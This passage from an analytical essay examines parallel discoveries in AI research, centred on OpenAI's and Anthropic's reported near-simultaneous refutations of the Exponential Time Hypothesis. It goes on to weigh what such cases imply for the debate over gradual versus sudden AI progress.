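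Two unrelated methods would be unlikely to arrive at this particular expression, since any exponent that grows more slowly than n would have been enough. The expression also changes easily. The version OpenAI checked in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, has (log log n)² where the paper has log log n. (Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem.) The matching bounds therefore suggest that the two models used closely related ideas and pushed them equally far, but they don't prove it, because different algorithms can run into the same obstacle and end up with the same running time.

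According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm also works for conditions with any fixed number of variables, not only three, and it counts the solutions as well as determining whether any exist. A full comparison of the two discoveries would have to cover these extensions too, because the discoveries may overlap without being identical, as Cook's and Levin's results did.

The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's faster version tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a formula. The refutation matters because many other results relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assumed it or a stronger one.

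Those 800 papers are a poor guide to how many people were close to the discovery, because someone who assumes that a fast algorithm doesn't exist, in order to prove something else, isn't looking for one.

#### What each company could have known

Anthropic could have learned from OpenAI's results before 16 October. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October, including a proof of the unique games conjecture and a much faster method for multiplying matrices. Both results address famous problems in the same field as ETH. Anyone who read the release could study the proofs and learn that current models could settle such problems. If it prompted Anthropic to try ETH, the two discoveries weren't fully independent, even though the release didn't contain the answer.

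OpenAI had no comparable hint from Anthropic. It had been working through open problems since September at the latest, and two of its manuscripts on theoretical computer science are dated 23 September.

A leak is also possible. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* explains that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study the new results. For ETH it recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, and according to Novaknown the three signed no confidentiality agreement. There is no sign that any of them told Anthropic anything, and if both companies' dates are right, a leak would have mattered only within hours of the discovery. But Anthropic may have known that an announcement was coming, or have had a finished paper ready and published it after seeing OpenAI's. The shared publication date therefore adds almost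 nothing to the evidence from 16 October.

#### How surprising the coincidence is

If people had been refuting ETH at a steady rate of once every 27 years, the chance of another refutation within ten days of the first would be about 0.1 percent. As with Heartbleed, the obvious conclusion is that the rate wasn't steady. Both companies had new models that were much better at mathematics than any available a year earlier.

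Two companies that try thousands of problems will produce some coincidences, so a same-day discovery is less remarkable than it looks. OpenAI's models solved under 10 percent of the problems they were given, so 372 solutions imply more than 3,720 attempts. If Anthropic tried the same problems and solved a random tenth of them, the two companies would have about 37 solutions in common. Suppose each company found each of those solutions on a random day within the same three months. Any particular pair would have about a 1 percent chance of falling on the same day, but the chance of at least one same-day pair among the 37 would be about 34 percent.

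All of these numbers except OpenAI's are invented, and the real overlap could be much larger, because some problems are easier than others for every model. A second case soon followed. Both companies had also proved that VP ≠ VNP by late November, according to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity by Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch. This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, about which formulas a short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute.

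Several other proofs that ETH is false appeared afterwards. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler one by 28 October. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who supplied the main ideas and used ChatGPT extensively to explore them. These proofs don't count as independent discoveries, because their authors already knew that ETH was false. They show that people could find a much simpler proof within days or weeks of learning that ETH had been refuted.

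So the case is little evidence of crowding among human theorists, thousands of whom knew the problem. It suggests that ETH had become easy for a few very capable systems. Fourteen million tokens is roughly ten million words, a small amount of text for a company that runs such models all day. Any third company with a comparable model could presumably have found the algorithm too, if it had asked the model.

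### No rate for AI research

The cases can be graded on the three criteria, but they can't be turned into a rate.

| Case | Gap | Sameness of the idea | Evidence of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 to 16 years | Same calculation, different uses | Fair |
| Variational autoencoder | 27 days | Very close | Good |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 | Same day | Close | Weak, since both followed o1 |
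| NSA and MoBA | 2 days | Partial | Fair, with shared earlier methods |
| Olympiad gold | 2 days, set by the contest | Same score, methods mostly unknown | Fair |
| Unclonable encryption | 3 hours | Same result | Separate work, but one model and one talk |
| ETH | Same day, as reported | Same result and running time | Fair, with a possible prompt on 6 October |

People remember these cases because two teams made the discovery, so the list has the same fault as Ogburn and Thomas's in that it omits discoveries made by only one team. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from one team at Google in 2017, and no second team is known to have had it at the time. Others might have found it independently within a year, but the paper's publication made it impossible to find out.

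Conference rules are the closest thing AI has to an official definition of parallel work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has told reviewers not to reject a paper because of similar work that appeared online within the two months before submission. ICLR, another large conference, has used a four-month window and counted only work published at a peer-reviewed venue. Each rule sets an observation window for deciding who deserves credit. The conferences don't publish how many submissions had similar work appear within the window, and the rules don't require evidence that the authors were unaware of that work.

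The best attempt to count parallel discoveries is the comparison with physics in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, but it relies on citation patterns, which fast online publication may distort. Nobody appears to have asked a large sample of machine-learning researchers whether a rival has beaten them to a discovery, as Hagstrom asked scientists in 1966. Software can find papers with nearly identical abstracts, but it would also pick up plagiarism, follow-up work and teams that cite each other.

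Mathematics problems could supply the first real rate, because companies now run their models on long lists of them and it's usually clear whether two proofs establish the same theorem. Each company would have to publish the problems it tried and failed to solve, along with dated records of its successes. Suppose a second company tried OpenAI's list before seeing any answers and solved 200 problems, including 60 of the 372 that OpenAI had solved. The capture-recapture method would then estimate that about 372 × 200 / 60, or 1,240, problems are within reach of such models. That would be an underestimate if the same problems are easy for both companies' models, as is probably the case.

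### False signals of a crowded search

Four things can make AI teams look as if they had reached an idea separately when they hadn't.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including some who had worked on its reasoning models. Researchers who change employers remember which approaches worked and which failed. Even without describing anything confidential, they can steer a new team away from the approaches that failed, and the two companies' papers will then look like independent discoveries.

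Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, and in July 2024 on one called Strawberry that was meant to improve reasoning. Rivals therefore had some idea of OpenAI's direction before it announced o1. A rumour like this reveals much less than a paper would, but it may be enough for a team to decide what to work on for the next six months.

**Training on a rival's output.** A company can train its model to imitate the answers of another company's model, which is called distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages in their training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Distillation could explain why two models have similar abilities, but it is a poorer explanation for why two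 papers describe the same training method, since a model's answers don't reveal how its developers trained it.

A model can also repeat a discovery that it has read. GPT-5 found existing solutions in the literature to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which were listed as open because the maintainer of the list hadn't known about the solutions. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the model had solved the problems itself. If GPT-5 had produced the proofs without citing them, it would have been much harder to tell whether it had rediscovered or remembered them, as it was for Wallis and the numbered tables.

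**Knowing that something can be done** is probably the most common of the four, and it requires no misconduct. Suppose five teams are trying an approach that most people think is hopeless, and each has a 1 percent chance of success per month. On average, one succeeds every 20 months. Then one team announces that the approach works but keeps the details secret. Forty teams start on it, and each has a 5 percent chance per month because they no longer give up at the first setback. Together they now average two successes a month.

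The idea became widespread only after the announcement, so the gap of about two weeks between the later successes is not evidence that it was widespread before. The 20 months is the useful figure for judging how easily the original discovery could have been lost. The 130 days between o1 and its two Chinese successors are closer to a measure of how quickly rivals can follow than of the wait for an independent discovery, although a company planning its strategy may care more about the speed of rivals.

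### Many competitors and gradual progress

Parallel discoveries bear on an old dispute about whether AI will advance gradually or in sudden jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. His reason was that building it would be profitable and many competent groups are trying. A big jump would require all of them to overlook something valuable that was within reach.

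In terms of the Poisson model, Christiano argues that μ is high for valuable ideas. If μ were 3, only 5 percent of such ideas would go undiscovered, but if it were 0.5, 61 percent would, and large oversights would be normal.

The economist Robin Hanson had argued for a similar view on different grounds in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment. Hanson held that progress in most technologies comes from many small innovations, spread across many firms that copy from and trade with one another. A single team was therefore unlikely to get far ahead of all the others combined.

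One of Yudkowsky's replies is that crowds often look in the wrong place. Researchers follow fashion, and companies are much worse at finding the best research idea than traders are at pricing a share, so a valuable idea may have few people near it. This is a dispute about μ itself, and Clancy's point about ideas whose value nobody recognises in advance supports Yudkowsky's view.

Another reply would hold even if μ were high. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom sets off k others on average. If k is 0.99, a reaction that starts with 1,000 atoms has almost died out after 1,000 generations. If k is 1.01, it has grown about 21,000-fold. Raising k by 2 percent is enough to move from one outcome to the other, and the change would be just as abrupt if ten rival teams were making the same small improvements. An AI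 that improves itself might have a similar threshold.

A short lead could then matter a lot. If AI systems' abilities double every year, a team three months ahead of its rivals has systems 19 percent more capable than theirs. If abilities double every month, its systems are eight times as capable. Hanson expects rivals to catch up, but that depends on their copying faster than the leader improves.

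#### What the cases support

The recent cases favour Christiano and Hanson on the size of leads. Two companies matched much of o1's ability within 130 days, two reached the same olympiad score in the same week, and two refuted ETH at most ten days apart. None of these cases suggests a field in which one project is years ahead. But the evidence has the usual bias, because a company that is far ahead in secret would be missing from any list of parallel discoveries, as GCHQ was for a quarter of a century.

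Christiano's record is weaker on the pace of progress. In 2021 he put the chance that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025 below 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. At those limits, Yudkowsky had given the actual outcome twice the probability, which is modest evidence in his favor, equivalent to one correct call of a coin toss. Progress was faster than Christiano expected, but a slightly worse system did come before the gold, as his argument predicts. Google DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold that year.

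Matrix multiplication is a harder case for gradualism. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n^ω, and mathematicians have been lowering the known upper limit on ω since 1969. The limit fell by only 0.0043 in 36 years, from about 2.3755 in 1990 to 2.37117 after a Google DeepMind result in August 2026. In October, about two months later, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, a fall 28 times as large. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI then proved 2.25 optimal, a possibility that had not occurred to Gasarch. At least one other leading company had been working on the same problem, but its small improvement did not indicate that a much larger one was near.

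The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) shows a similar break. Before October, the best methods for 3-SAT took about 1.31^n steps, and researchers had spent decades lowering that base by small amounts. Then two companies found methods whose running time doesn't grow exponentially. Having many competitors had kept the two companies close to each other, but progress was still sudden because both had the same new kind of tool and advanced at the same time.

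Christiano could answer that neither result changed anything outside mathematics. His argument is about things that people would pay for, and OpenAI's ETH algorithm is no faster than trying every combination on any formula that a computer can hold. A jump in a theoretical limit may be compatible with steady growth in what AI earns or does. That answer is reasonable for these two problems, but his argument then depends on useful abilities being less prone to jumps than theorems are. Parallel discoveries can't settle whether they are, because they show how close rivals are to each other, not how far the rivals advance together.
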